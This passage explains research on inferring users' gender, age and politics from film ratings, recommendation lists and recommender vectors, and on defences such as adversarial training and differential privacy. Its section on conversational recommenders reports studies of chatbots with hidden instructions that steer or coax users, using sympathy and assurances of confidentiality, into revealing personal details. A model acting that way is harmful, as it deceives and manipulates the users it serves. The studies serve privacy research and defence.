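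The age results are also weaker than they sound. Sun and colleagues predicted a new Flixster user's age to within about five years on average after five questions. However, every method they tested had an average error between roughly 5 and 5.4 years, even a poor method after only two questions. Choosing better questions improved the estimate by about five months. The average user in their data was 24, and the small error probably owes more to users being close in age than to the questions.

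Their interview supports the finding that inferring an attribute need not harm recommendations. After five questions on MovieLens, its RMSE was 0.9209, slightly lower than the 0.9264 for an interview designed only to predict ratings.

Sun and colleagues suggest that users can protect themselves by answering only the first few questions. According to their figures, stopping after three reduces the accuracy for gender from 69% to 64%, while the RMSE rises by only 0.3%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the 69% is the accuracy after ten questions, while the rise in RMSE is measured from five. It still suggests that users can skip the later questions with little effect on their recommendations. The protection may not last, though, since the service will go on collecting ratings after the interview.

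### Patents and real services

None of these experiments shows that a real service has chosen questions to learn a private attribute, but there was commercial interest in the idea. Three of the four people behind the attack applied for a patent on the classifier, *Inferring User Demographic Information from Ratings* (Ioannidis, Weinsberg and Bhagat, 2015). The application presents the method as a way to improve recommendations and choose advertisements, whereas their research paper describes it as malicious. A companion application, Thomson Licensing's *Proposing objects to a user to efficiently discover demographics from item ratings* (2015), covers the interview itself, in which the system shows an item, collects a rating, checks its confidence and repeats the process if confidence is too low. A patent database lists that application as inactive. Neither application shows that anyone used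 the method on customers.

Netflix asks new members to choose a few titles they like, though they can skip this step. Netflix explains in its help page *How Netflix's Recommendations System Works* that these choices start the recommendations and that later viewing supersedes them. It also states that the system does not use demographic information such as age or gender for recommendations, but this does not cover other possible uses of the data. Members pick titles instead of giving star ratings, which limits the Gaussian method. The tree of likes and dislikes would be easier to adapt.

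### Recommendations by conversation

In a conversational recommender, the user describes what they want in words, and the system asks follow-up questions. *Federated Conversational Recommender System* (Lin, Wang and Caverlee, 2025) warns that preferences expressed this way are easy for a person to read and could reveal someone's finances, politics or health if they leaked. It proposes keeping the preference data decentralized and adding a mathematical limit on what the system can reveal about any one user. The paper reports that recommendations remain competitive with those of a system without these protections. A service could also use the conversation itself to pry, even if no stored preferences leaked.

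*Beyond Memorization* (2023) describes a chatbot with a public task, such as helping with travel plans, and a hidden task of steering the conversation toward remarks that reveal personal attributes. The user cannot see the instructions that set the hidden task. In a simulation, language models available in 2023 could already carry out this attack. A film service that conceals why it picked its questions works the same way, but the chatbot can ask about anything.

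In a later experiment, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three open-weight language models and four sets of instructions. The first set was harmless. The second told the chatbot to ask for personal details in every reply, and the third told it to help with the user's request before asking. The fourth added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

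The chatbots that sought personal details obtained significantly more of them than the harmless ones. The sympathetic approach was the most effective, although Zhan and colleagues had expected the third approach to collect the most. In many respects, participants rated the sympathetic approach as nearly as safe for their privacy as the harmless chatbots. These ratings are better evidence about what users notice than an unchanged RMSE, because they come from people who had just used the chatbots.

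The participants typed in the details themselves, however, so the experiment measured how much a chatbot can persuade people to disclose, not how much it can infer from their tastes. A film chatbot could do both by asking what someone thought of *Juno*, which predicted ideology in the American survey data, and then asking whom they watched it with.

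## What recommendation lists and trained models reveal

The attacks described so far need a person's ratings, but many people who never see the ratings can see what a service derives from them. A flatmate sees the suggested films on a shared television, and an engineer or outside contractor may have the vectors that the recommender computes for each user. These suggestions and vectors may also reveal the user's gender or age.

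### Inference from recommendation lists

A good recommender suggests films like the ones a user enjoyed, so someone who rates many costume dramas will probably get more of them. But a recommendation list is a weaker clue than a rating history, because it may have only 10 or 20 titles, some of them popular films that the service suggests to almost everyone.

Zhang and Liu trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M and tried to infer each user's gender, age bracket and occupation from the top 20 films it suggested to them. Their weakest attacker has only these lists and the attributes of some other users, and trains a neural network on the suggested films' ID numbers.

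The strongest attacker also has the contributors' viewing records. It uses them to train a substitute recommender, choosing the type whose lists best match the real ones (about 62% of the top 20 films were the same). The substitute supplies a vector for each film. The attacker then adds the 30 most similar films to the target's list of 20, and trains a classifier that learns how much weight to give each film.

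| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Lists only | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 71.7% | 68.0–71.0% | 76.4% |
| Age (7 groups) | about 35% | 32.7–35.0% | 46.5% |
| Occupation (21 groups) | 12.6% | 11.8–12.8% | 21.4% |

The base rate for occupation comes from the 759 MovieLens users who described themselves as college or graduate students, the largest of the 21 categories.

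With only the recommendation lists, the neural network was no more accurate than always guessing the largest group. It did distinguish men from women to some extent. Its F-score for gender was about 0.64, while always answering "male" would score 0.42 if Zhang and Liu averaged the F-scores for men and women equally, or 0.60 if they weighted them by group size. But the network labelled too many men as women to beat the constant guess on accuracy.

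With viewing records and attributes from 90% of the contributors, the strongest attacker beat the base rate by 5 percentage points for gender, 12 for age and 9 for occupation. With both from only 10% of the contributors, accuracy was 75.2% for gender, 37.1% for age and 15.4% for occupation, so the extra data helped much more with age than with gender. An attacker with no viewing records, who instead used a language model to turn film titles into vectors, reached 73.9% accuracy for gender.

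Zhang and Liu then attacked FairMI, a recommender designed to keep private attributes out of its vectors. FairMI cut the strongest attacker's lead over the base rate for gender by more than half, from 4.7 points to 2.2, although Zhang and Liu take the small drop in accuracy, from 76.4% to 73.9%, as a sign that their attack is robust. They also replaced some of the suggested films with others from the same category. This lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, which makes sense if much of the information about gender lies in the category.

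### Adding random films to the list

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* tests a cruder defence, which replaces suggestions with films drawn at random from the whole catalogue. The recommender uses a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triples such as (Carla, rated, *Braveheart*). It represents each user and film as a vector, and the relation between them as a rotation. If rotating Carla's vector brings it close to a film's vector, the film is a good suggestion for her.

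The attacker trains a smaller model of the same kind on a graph that includes other people's genders. For each target, the attacker uses this model to check whether "male" or "female" fits better with the films on the list. The test covered a random 10% of users in each of two datasets, MovieLens 100K and Yahoo Movies, and the results below are averages of five runs. "Quality" is the recommender's total score for the ten films, as a share of its total for the original list.

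| Real + random films | 10 + 0 | 7 + 3 | 5 + 5 | 3 + 7 | 0 + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender accuracy | 71% | 65% | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| MovieLens, quality | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Yahoo, gender accuracy | 71% | 69% | 68% | 66% | 51% |
| Yahoo, quality | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

About 71% of the users in both datasets are men, so always answering "male" would be as accurate as the attack on the original lists. The paper compares the attack only with random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, and calls its success well above that. The right-hand column is better evidence of a leak. With ten random films the attack was right about half the time, so the extra 20 points must come from the real suggestions. An attacker who combined this information with the base rate would probably do better than 71%.

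The defence makes recommendations much worse. On MovieLens, a completely random list keeps 52% of the quality score, so a score of 0.77 means that the list has lost about half of its advantage over random films. On Yahoo, the same loss lowered the attack's accuracy by only three points. The protection might also weaken over time, because the random films change each time the service produces a list, while the real suggestions tend to reappear. Someone who saw several of a user's lists could ignore the films that appeared only once.

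### Lists that belong to nobody

Calandrino and colleagues also used the Netflix Prize data to simulate public "also bought" lists, which describe no particular user, and tried their attack on them. The attack recovered 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users, which would be about nine films for a user with 200 ratings, and 90% of the inferences were correct.

Nine films are weak evidence of gender, as Strucks's experiments with short histories showed, although the attacker could add the films it already knew about. The main danger here is that the attack exposes the films themselves, some of which may be sensitive.

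### Reading gender from user vectors

The vectors that a recommender computes for its users can reflect gender or age even though nobody enters either into them, as the apparently gendered axis in the Netflix data suggested.

Researchers use a probe to measure how much a vector reveals. They freeze the trained recommender so that the vectors no longer change, then train a small classifier on the vectors of labelled users and test it on other users. The method is the same as for rating histories, but with perhaps 30 to 200 numbers per user instead of thousands of films. An attacker who had obtained the vectors would do the same.

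Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, probed a recommender called MultVAE on MovieLens 1M. Its encoder compresses the list of films a user has rated, ignoring the star ratings, into a short vector, which its decoder uses to predict which films the user would choose. A probe predicting gender from the vector reached a balanced accuracy of 70.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Logistic regression on full rating histories reached about 71% to 78%, so the vector keeps most of what the history reveals about gender.

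An attacker does not need many labelled users. In *FedAU2*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 20% of the users, roughly 680 people, in a version of MovieLens 1M with equal numbers of men and women. The probe correctly predicted the gender of 70% to 72% of the remaining users, depending on the recommender. When it predicted which of three age groups users belonged to, its balanced accuracy was 55% to 62%, compared with 33% for guessing.

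Services also frequently share vectors of users and films with outside providers, partly because people assume that nobody can interpret them, according to *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026). Beková and Alves tested this assumption for films, using vectors that language models had computed from plot descriptions. The attacker ranked 5,000 titles by how close each title's own vector was to the film's vector. They scored the attack by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across six language models, and from 0.91 to 0.99 when the description included the title. If a company replaces film titles with such vectors before sharing ratings, the recipient can therefore recover many of the titles and then run the attacks on rating histories.

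### Adversarial training

A provider can try to keep gender out of the vectors while it trains the recommender. It adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict each user's gender from the vector. The recommender then minimizes a loss with two parts:

total loss = L_rec − λ × L_adv.

L_rec measures how badly the recommender predicts the films a user chose. L_adv measures how badly the adversary predicts gender. For each user, L_adv is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the adversary gave to the correct answer. L_adv is subtracted from L_rec, so a worse prediction by the adversary lowers the recommender's total loss. λ sets how much recommendation quality the provider will give up for privacy.

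Suppose a change to the vectors would raise L_rec from 1.00 to 1.10 and lower the adversary's probability for the correct gender from 80% to 50%. L_adv would then rise from 0.22 to 0.69. With λ at 1, the total loss falls from 0.78 to 0.41, so the recommender makes the change. With λ at 0.1, the total rises from 0.98 to 1.03, so the recommender leaves the vectors as they are.

Meanwhile, the adversary adjusts its own weights to reduce L_adv. The two networks therefore train against each other, and gender should gradually disappear from the vectors. The provider must know the gender of the users it trains on, so this method does not protect people from the provider.

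*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to use this idea in a recommender. Its attacker sees both the films a user has rated and the new recommendations. On MovieLens 100K, the attack's AUC for gender fell from 0.766 to 0.604 when each user received 35 recommendations, and to 0.528 with 45. The recommendations remained almost as accurate. Of the 35 films recommended to each user, an average of 5.3 were ones the researchers had removed from the user's history, compared with 5.5 without the defence.

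These numbers probably overstate the protection. For each list of 35 recommendations, Beigi and colleagues first removed 35 real ratings from the test user's history. The attacker's classifier had learned from intact histories, so it might have done worse on the altered ones whatever the recommender suggested. The undefended recommender should have shown the same effect, but its AUC is 0.7662 for 35, 40 and 45 recommendations alike, which suggests that they tested it on unaltered histories. An attacker who knew about the defence could also train on defended lists.

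The experiment by Ganhör and colleagues is a better test because they trained a new probe on the defended vectors. Its balanced accuracy for gender was 57.2%, down from 70.7%, so adversarial training removed about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing. They measured recommendation quality by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when films the user chose appear nearer the top of the list. NDCG fell from 0.621 to 0.593, or 4.5%.

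Ganhör and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to the length of training. The ordinary recommender performed best early in training and then began to fit coincidences in the data. When they trained it to the end, its NDCG was 0.591, no better than the defended version's. The adversary itself may therefore have barely reduced the quality of the recommendations. But gender disappeared from the vectors only late in training, so a provider that wanted this protection would still have to accept the lower quality.

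### Newer methods

Adversarial training can be unstable. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, giving the adversary more weight first lowered the attacker's AUC, but raised it again beyond a certain point. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids training two networks against each other. It treats the vectors of all women as one cloud of points and those of all men as another, and calculates a third cloud between them. During training, it moves both groups toward this middle cloud while limiting the harm to recommendations. If the two groups' clouds coincided exactly, no classifier could tell women from men by their vectors.

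Other researchers remove the attribute after training, which they call attribute unlearning. Ordinary unlearning makes a model forget particular training data, such as the ratings of a user who has closed an account. That does not help here, because gender was never in the training data and the recommender would learn it again from the same ratings.

*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the finished vectors to hide several attributes. It makes a separate copy of the vectors for each attribute and changes that copy until a helper classifier can no longer link the vectors to the attribute. For gender, it measures the link by comparing the probability that the classifier gives to a user's true gender with the probability it gives to the genders of randomly chosen users. If the vector reveals nothing about gender, the two are equal on average. *LEGO* limits how far each vector can move,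 to protect the recommendations. The final vector is a weighted average of the copies, with weights chosen to hide all the attributes at once.

With separate copies, the provider needs only one new copy and new weights when users ask to hide another attribute. Hiding attributes one after another is less reliable, since removing the second can make the first inferable again. Hiding one attribute also doesn't ensure that the others are hidden. When Beigi and colleagues trained only against a gender adversary, the AUC for gender fell to 0.533, but the AUC for age was still 0.679, compared with 0.705 without any defence.

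Li and colleagues apply adversarial training to federated recommenders, in which each user's phone keeps the ratings and sends only model updates to a server. Their adversary affects a user's vector only when it predicts that user's gender correctly, which makes training more stable. The table compares their results for three recommenders with those of Ganhör and colleagues, all for gender on MovieLens 1M.

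| Recommender | Probe's balanced accuracy before | After | Change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultVAE (Ganhör and colleagues) | 70.7% | 57.2% | −4.5% |
| FedNCF (Li and colleagues) | 70.3% | 51.4% | −9.7% |
| FedVAE (Li and colleagues) | 72.0% | 55.4% | −4.2% |
| FedRAP (Li and colleagues) | 70.9% | 62.8% | +2.4% |

The defence worked best on FedNCF, where it also reduced recommendation quality the most. FedRAP's recommendations improved slightly, but it was by far the weakest recommender to begin with. An older defence, which adds random noise to the whole model, gave less protection and harmed recommendations more. On FedNCF, the probe still scored 61.8% and NDCG fell by 21%.

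Federated training creates another leak, because each phone must train the adversary on the user's true gender and send the resulting updates to the server. In the adversary's last layer, these updates point in opposite directions for women and men, so whoever runs the server can infer the user's gender from them. Li and colleagues found that such an attack identified gender correctly up to 90% of the time, far more often than a probe on the undefended vectors. They added randomness to the adversary, which reduced the attack's accuracy to 58% on FedVAE.

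### Why a new probe finds what the adversary missed

When Ganhör and colleagues increased the weight on the adversary, its balanced accuracy on MovieLens fell close to 50%. Newly trained probes did better than the adversary at every setting the researchers tried, so the adversary's accuracy alone would have understated what could still be inferred about users from the vectors.

The recommender learns to defeat one particular adversary, which is easier than removing the information. For example, if each vector were a single number, it might be near −2 for half of the women, near +2 for the other half, and near 0 for men. Both groups would then have the same average, so an adversary that is a logistic regression, which can only learn that higher numbers point to one gender, could do no better than predict 50% for everyone. A probe with a hidden layer could learn that numbers far from zero belong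 to women and classify everyone correctly. Real adversaries also have hidden layers, but the recommender can still arrange the vectors in patterns they don't detect.

The adversary also trains on vectors that change at every step, and it may lose a pattern just before the pattern becomes useful again. A probe starts training after the vectors have stopped changing and can continue for as long as necessary.

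The same problem occurs outside recommender systems. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Elazar and Goldberg, who recovered substantial information about writers from text representations even after adversarial training to hide it. According to the paper, complete removal is especially unlikely when the adversary has limited capacity or when the attribute is correlated with what the model has to predict. That correlation is always present in film recommendation. A recommender that could not distinguish fans of costume dramas from fans of war films would hide gender better, but it would also make worse suggestions.

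Some published results nevertheless show an AUC of 0.5, which would mean that the probe does no better than chance. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested several defences on MovieLens 1M, using only people whose data was not used in training. The lowest AUC they achieved was about 0.6 for both gender and age. They give two possible explanations for the scores of 0.5 elsewhere. Most researchers test on the same users they trained the recommender on, and a model can learn to hide the gender of those users without learning to hide anyone else's. Alternatively, the probe may have memorized its own training users, so its predictions for other people are close to random.

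The first explanation may apply to Li and colleagues, whose recommender was trained on data from every test user. Their 51.4% is therefore weak evidence about someone who joins the service later. Even when a probe fails, a better one, or the same one with more labelled users, might succeed.

### Clean lists from leaky vectors

Vassøy and colleagues also compared what the vectors reveal with what the lists reveal. They used two attacks on each user's top 40 recommendations, one a neural network and the other a very simple method. The simple method looks up the share of each film's ratings that came from women and uses the median share as the user's score. A user with a high score is more likely to be a woman.

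As the defences became stronger, the AUC of both attacks on the lists approached 0.5, while the AUC for the vectors was still about 0.6. A list shows only the 40 highest-ranked films, so small differences between vectors often leave it unchanged. A provider concerned only about people who see the lists could therefore stop strengthening its defences at this point to avoid further harm to the recommendations, but a provider that shares its vectors would need stronger defences.

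A stronger attack might still infer something about users from the lists. On simulated data with small differences between the groups, the neural network did worse than the median, although its inputs included the same audience shares. Vassøy and colleagues recommend trusting whichever attack scores highest and do not rule out that an ideal classifier could learn as much from some lists as from the vectors.

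Lists can reveal gender even when the recommender does not use it. Suppose that 60% of women and 30% of men have seen a service's most popular film, and the service recommends it to everyone else. The film then appears on the lists of 40% of women and 70% of men, so finding it on a list suggests that the user is a man, even though women are its main audience. Vassøy and colleagues observed this reversal in their simulations. The median method scored below 0.5 on lists of popular films because it treated a mainly female audience as a sign of a female user, but an attacker who noticed the pattern could correct the guesses just by swapping the labels.

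## Measuring and limiting leakage with information theory

Researchers tested the defences for user vectors against particular classifiers, so a better classifier might still infer the attribute. Information theory provides limits that hold for every possible classifier. It can also show which changes to a rating history hide an attribute with the least distortion. However, these calculations require the joint distribution of the attribute and the ratings, which is hard to estimate from a survey of about a thousand people.

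### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a share p of users are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, the entropy of party is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a person's party is 1 bit if the two parties are equal in size, 0.47 bits if 90% of people are Democrats, and zero if everyone is a Democrat. Mutual information is the average amount by which the released data lower this entropy. It is zero only if the data and the party are statistically independent.

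Suppose a service has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 80% of the Democrats but 20% of the Republicans like a certain show. Before seeing any ratings, an attacker has 1 bit of uncertainty about a user's party. Of the people who like the show, 80% are Democrats, and of those who don't, 80% are Republicans. Learning whether a user likes the show therefore reduces the uncertainty to H(0.8) = 0.722 bits, so the mutual information between party and liking the show is 0.278 bits. An attacker who guesses the more likely party is right 80% of the time.

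Now suppose users flip their answers a quarter of the time before releasing them. A Democrat reports liking the show with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and a Republican with probability 0.35. The leak falls to 1 − H(0.65) = 0.066 bits, and the attacker's accuracy falls to 65%.

The flips cut the leak in bits by about three quarters but only halved the attacker's advantage over a coin toss, from 30 percentage points to 15. For small leaks, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of that advantage. A leak that sounds negligible can therefore still be useful to an attacker. With two equal groups, 0.01 bits is enough for 56% accuracy.

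### The attacker's gain and the least revealing change

Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, derive mutual information from what an attacker gains. Their attacker assigns a probability to each party and is penalized by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. The adversary in adversarial training has the same penalty.

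In the one-show example, the attacker's best prediction before seeing the answer is 50% for each party, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. After seeing a truthful answer, the attacker assigns 80% to the likelier party. The loss is then 0.32 bits if that party is correct and 2.32 bits if it is not, or 0.722 bits on average. The answer therefore reduces the average loss by 0.278 bits, which is the mutual information between the party and the answer. This reduction equals the mutual information for any attribute and any released data.

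A defence should make this gain small without changing the data too much. Let S be the private attribute, Y the user's true data and U what the user releases. The defence is a table of probabilities p(u | y), which gives the chance of releasing u when the truth is y. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz choose the table that solves

minimize I(S; U), subject to average d(Y, U) ≤ Δ,

where I is mutual information, d measures the distortion (for example, the number of changed entries), and Δ is the largest average distortion that users will accept. They assume that the attacker knows the joint distribution of S and Y as well as the table, and has unlimited computing power. The only thing hidden from it is how the random draws turned out.

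The choice of table matters even when the amount of distortion is fixed. Here are two ways to change a quarter of the answers in the one-show example:

| | Truthful answers | Flip a quarter of all answers | Turn half of the "not liked" answers into "liked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Mutual information | 0.278 bits | 0.066 bits | 0.091 bits |
| Attacker's accuracy | 80% | 65% | 65% |
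| Republicans among "not liked" answers | 80% | 65% | 80% |

The two rules are equally good when measured by accuracy. But under the one-sided rule, a user who still releases "not liked" has no protection, and mutual information reflects this.

The problem is convex, so a program can find the best table without getting stuck at a worse one. Convexity here means that if a user secretly tosses a coin to choose between two rules, the combined rule leaks no more than the average of the two. For example, the one-sided rule and its mirror image, which turns half of the "liked" answers into "not liked", each leak 0.091 bits. Choosing between them by a secret coin toss flips a quarter of all answers. This is the same as the other rule in the table, which leaks 0.066 bits.

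If a single show is even slightly partisan, perfect privacy, where I(S; U) is zero, leaves no information about the user's true answer. The released answer must be independent of party, and because there are only two possible answers, it must also be independent of the true one. With many shows, a defence can mix different types of viewers until each released profile has the same share of Democrats as the whole population, and still preserve some information about taste.

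### A ceiling on accuracy

Fano's inequality converts a leak in bits into a limit on accuracy. For an attribute with two values, it is

H(error rate) ≥ H(S) − I(S; U).

Anyone who knows the attacker's guess and whether it was right also knows the user's party. So whether the guess was right must be at least as uncertain as the party remains after the attacker has seen the data.

In the Politics-and-TV survey, 744 of the 1,218 respondents were Democrats, so the entropy of party was 0.964 bits. Five liked-or-not answers leaked 0.191 bits about party, leaving 0.773 bits of uncertainty. That corresponds to an error rate of 22.7%, so no method that uses only those five answers can predict party correctly more than about 77% of the time.

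The 71% that Salamatian and colleagues achieved is well below this ceiling, but it is the best possible result on those data, because no method can beat guessing the more common party for each of the 32 answer patterns. Fano's inequality is more useful when there are too many patterns to work out the best guess for each. The estimate of 0.191 bits may be slightly too high, because chance differences in a sample look like leakage. With 32 patterns and 1,218 people, this adds roughly 0.02 bits, and correcting for it would lower the ceiling by about one percentage point. The ceiling does not apply to an attacker who also sees the other 45 shows, since extra data can only increase the mutual information.

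Leaks of the same size can produce a wide range of accuracies. For example, a release could identify 22% of the respondents as Democrats with certainty and leave the other 78% at even odds. It would leak about 0.19 bits, similar to the five shows, but no rule would beat guessing "Democrat" for everyone, so accuracy would remain at 61%.

### Perfect privacy for the television data

Salamatian and colleagues, who included du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, were the first to test the framework on real data. A profile with 50 liked-or-not entries has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about a million billion, and the program needs a probability for every pair of true and released profiles. The researchers therefore grouped respondents with similar tastes into 25 clusters and replaced each person's profile with a typical one for their cluster. This left 25 × 25 = 625 probabilities to choose.

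Clustering alone changed about 12% of the entries, or 6.1 of the 50 shows per person, but gave little protection, since the 25 typical profiles still leaked 0.189 bits about party. The program then moved some people to the profiles of other clusters at random, and the leak fell quickly as it moved more of them. The leak reached zero when the average person had fewer than seven changed entries in total, which the researchers describe as just under 15%. With the original star ratings, clustering caused a distortion of about 0.75 per show, and perfect privacy required only about 0.05 more.

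Some profiles changed drastically. The cluster that watched Fox News, NFL football and *The O'Reilly Factor* was most likely to receive a profile featuring *The Daily Show*, NFL football and *The Colbert Report*. One of the two Democratic clusters mostly received a neutral profile with football, *Dexter* and *Family Guy*, while the other usually kept its own. These changes occur because every released profile must come from Republicans 39% of the time, as in the whole sample. If 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans share a profile, about 47 more Republicans have to adopt it.

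To check the result, Salamatian and colleagues ran logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation on the changed data. A little distortion made the classifier less accurate, and more made it no better than guessing. They do not say whether they recalculated the program's table for each fold without the test users. If they calculated it once from all respondents, the classifier had to fail, because the program had made party and profile independent in those same data.

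The 15% figure also needs a baseline. A service could achieve perfect privacy by releasing the same profile for everyone, such as a blank one with no liked shows. The share of entries changed by the blank profile would equal the share of "liked" entries in the real data. If the average respondent liked 10 of the 50 shows, it would change 20% of the entries, not much more than the optimized method. Salamatian and colleagues do not report the share of "liked" entries.

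Changing the data made rating predictions considerably less accurate. In five tests, the researchers hid 10% of the ratings and predicted them by matrix factorization. The average RMSE was 1.22 with the true data and 1.70 with the changed data, an increase of 40%. They call the additional errors small but say the result is preliminary. But if the hidden ratings were spread evenly from one to five stars, always predicting three would give an RMSE of 1.41. Even if the test also counted unrated shows as zeros, and all six values were equally common, a constant prediction would do about as well as predictions from the changed data. The experiment shows that the method can hide party from a classifier, but not that the profiles remain useful for recommending shows.

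The method is better suited to simpler data. Salamatian and colleagues also applied it to about 50,000 people from the US census, to hide whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The public data were gender, three age groups and four education levels, which form only 24 profiles, so the researchers didn't need clustering. They erased facts but didn't replace any with false ones. The complete profiles leaked 0.142 bits about income. Erasing an average of one of the three facts per person reduced this to about 0.025 bits, and erasing an average of 1.5 reduced it to zero.

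### When the estimated distribution is wrong

A real service would estimate the joint distribution from labelled users and then protect other people. Perfect privacy for the first group is not necessarily perfect for the second. Salamatian and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. Let e be the error of the estimate, calculated by adding up the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares in all cells of the table of attributes and profiles. The actual leak can then differ from the calculated one by at most

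3 × e × log₂(number of cells ÷ e).

Two parties and 25 clusters make 50 cells. If 5% of people are in the wrong cells, e is 0.1 and the limit is 0.3 × log₂ 500, or about 2.7 bits. Party has at most 1 bit of entropy, so this limit guarantees nothing. The formula also allows the average number of changed entries to exceed the target by 50 × 0.1 = 5.

An error of 0.1 is optimistic for this survey. If people were spread about evenly across the cells, a random sample of 1,218 would typically have an error of about 0.16. To bring the limit below the 0.19 bits that the clustered profiles originally leaked, the error would have to be about 0.005, which would take more than a million respondents.

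The formula covers the worst case, and the likely leak is much smaller. Even if party and profile were unrelated, chance would make 25 profiles appear to leak about 0.014 bits in a sample of this size. A defence that removes the apparent leak from the sample may leave a real one of about that size among new users. That would rarely change the best guess about anyone's party, because 61% of the people behind a typical profile would still be Democrats, give or take several points. This assumes that the new users come from the same population as the sample. A table calculated from survey volunteers in 2012 could be badly wrong for a streaming service's customers.

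One solution is to design the defence for a set of possible distributions, as Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz suggest. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) considers distributions whose entropy is above a chosen minimum. Another solution is to assume a simple linear model of ratings, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate.

### Central differential privacy

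Differential privacy avoids the problem because its guarantee holds for any distribution. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes several versions by whom people trust with the raw data. In the central version, everyone gives their true data to a trusted organization, which publishes only statistics with random noise added. Changing one person's entry in the database can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1.

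Under differential privacy, the published statistics will be almost the same whether or not a given user takes part, but an attacker may still be able to use them to guess that user's party. The attacker needs only the general pattern, for example that fans of *The O'Reilly Factor* are mostly Republicans, and no single person affects that pattern much.

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, built an attack this way. He trained naive Bayes on noisy counts from about 30,000 survey records and predicted people's occupation or marital status from facts such as their sex and education. Accuracy declined only gradually as he added noise, and the attack still worked to some extent at ε = 0.01, a very strict privacy setting. The attack was about as accurate for people whose records he left out of the counts. When the classifier was more than 80% sure of its answer, it was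 right up to 85% of the time in some tests.

Noise doesn't help much when the dataset is large. To infer party from 50 shows, naive Bayes uses counts of how many Democrats and Republicans like each one. Each labelled user affects 50 of these counts, so ε = 1 requires noise averaging about 50 people per count. For the 744 Democrats in the television survey, that is an error of nearly 7 percentage points in the share who like a show. For a service with 500,000 labelled Democrats, the error is 0.01 points, which barely affects the classifier.

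Supporters of differential privacy do not see this as a flaw. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), ten experts respond to a paper that used census data to predict voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses. They compare such predictions to inferring that a smoker has a raised risk of cancer. They argue that the medical research behind this inference did not violate the smoker's privacy, and that saying it did would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise objects to comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release, because that treats all general knowledge as a violation.

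Cormode agrees that his attack breaks no promise of differential privacy, but argues that staying out of the data does not help the victim, because the attacker learned something it could not have learned without the release. The two sides disagree mainly about what the publisher of a statistic owes people. The argument matters less for someone who gives their ratings to a service. The service already has the pattern and that person's history, and central differential privacy does not hide the history from it. Bun and colleagues point out that such a prediction changes when its input changes, and a user can change the input by altering their ratings.

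Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz raise a different objection, about people whose answers are correlated. Suppose that 10,000 people belong to groups of 100, and everyone in a group gives the same answer when asked whether they like a show. The number who like it is then a multiple of 100. Publishing that number with ε = 0.1 adds noise of about 10, so an attacker who rounds to the nearest hundred recovers the true number 99.3% of the time. If all 101 possible totals are equally likely, the release leaks at least 5.6 bits. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz can make the leak arbitrarily large for any ε by making the groups larger and more numerous. Real audiences are less uniform than this, but people in one household often do watch the same shows.

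### Local differential privacy

In the local version, people add the noise themselves and trust nobody with their true data. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) presents randomized response as an example. In a form that Liu (2020) discusses in *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy*, a user tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the user tosses again and answers according to the second coin. The released answer is true three quarters of the time, so this is the same as reversing each answer with probability one quarter.

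Any released answer is then at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other, which makes ε equal to ln 3, or about 1.1. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the answer for a Democrat ÷ probability for a Republican).

The fraction on the right cannot exceed 3, whatever the link between the show and the parties and whatever the attacker already knows. If the odds that a user is a Democrat start even, the answer can raise them to at most 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. For the show in the earlier example, they rise only to 65 to 35, because some Democrats dislike it and some Republicans like it.

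The guarantee weakens when users release many answers. If there were nine such shows, and people's answers were independent within each party, an attacker who took a majority vote of the randomized answers would be right 83% of the time, more often than with one truthful answer. With 50 shows, the limit on the change in odds is 3⁵⁰, which is too high to be useful. To keep it at 3 for the whole history by flipping entries independently, users would have to flip each entry with a probability of 49.5%, leaving almost pure noise.

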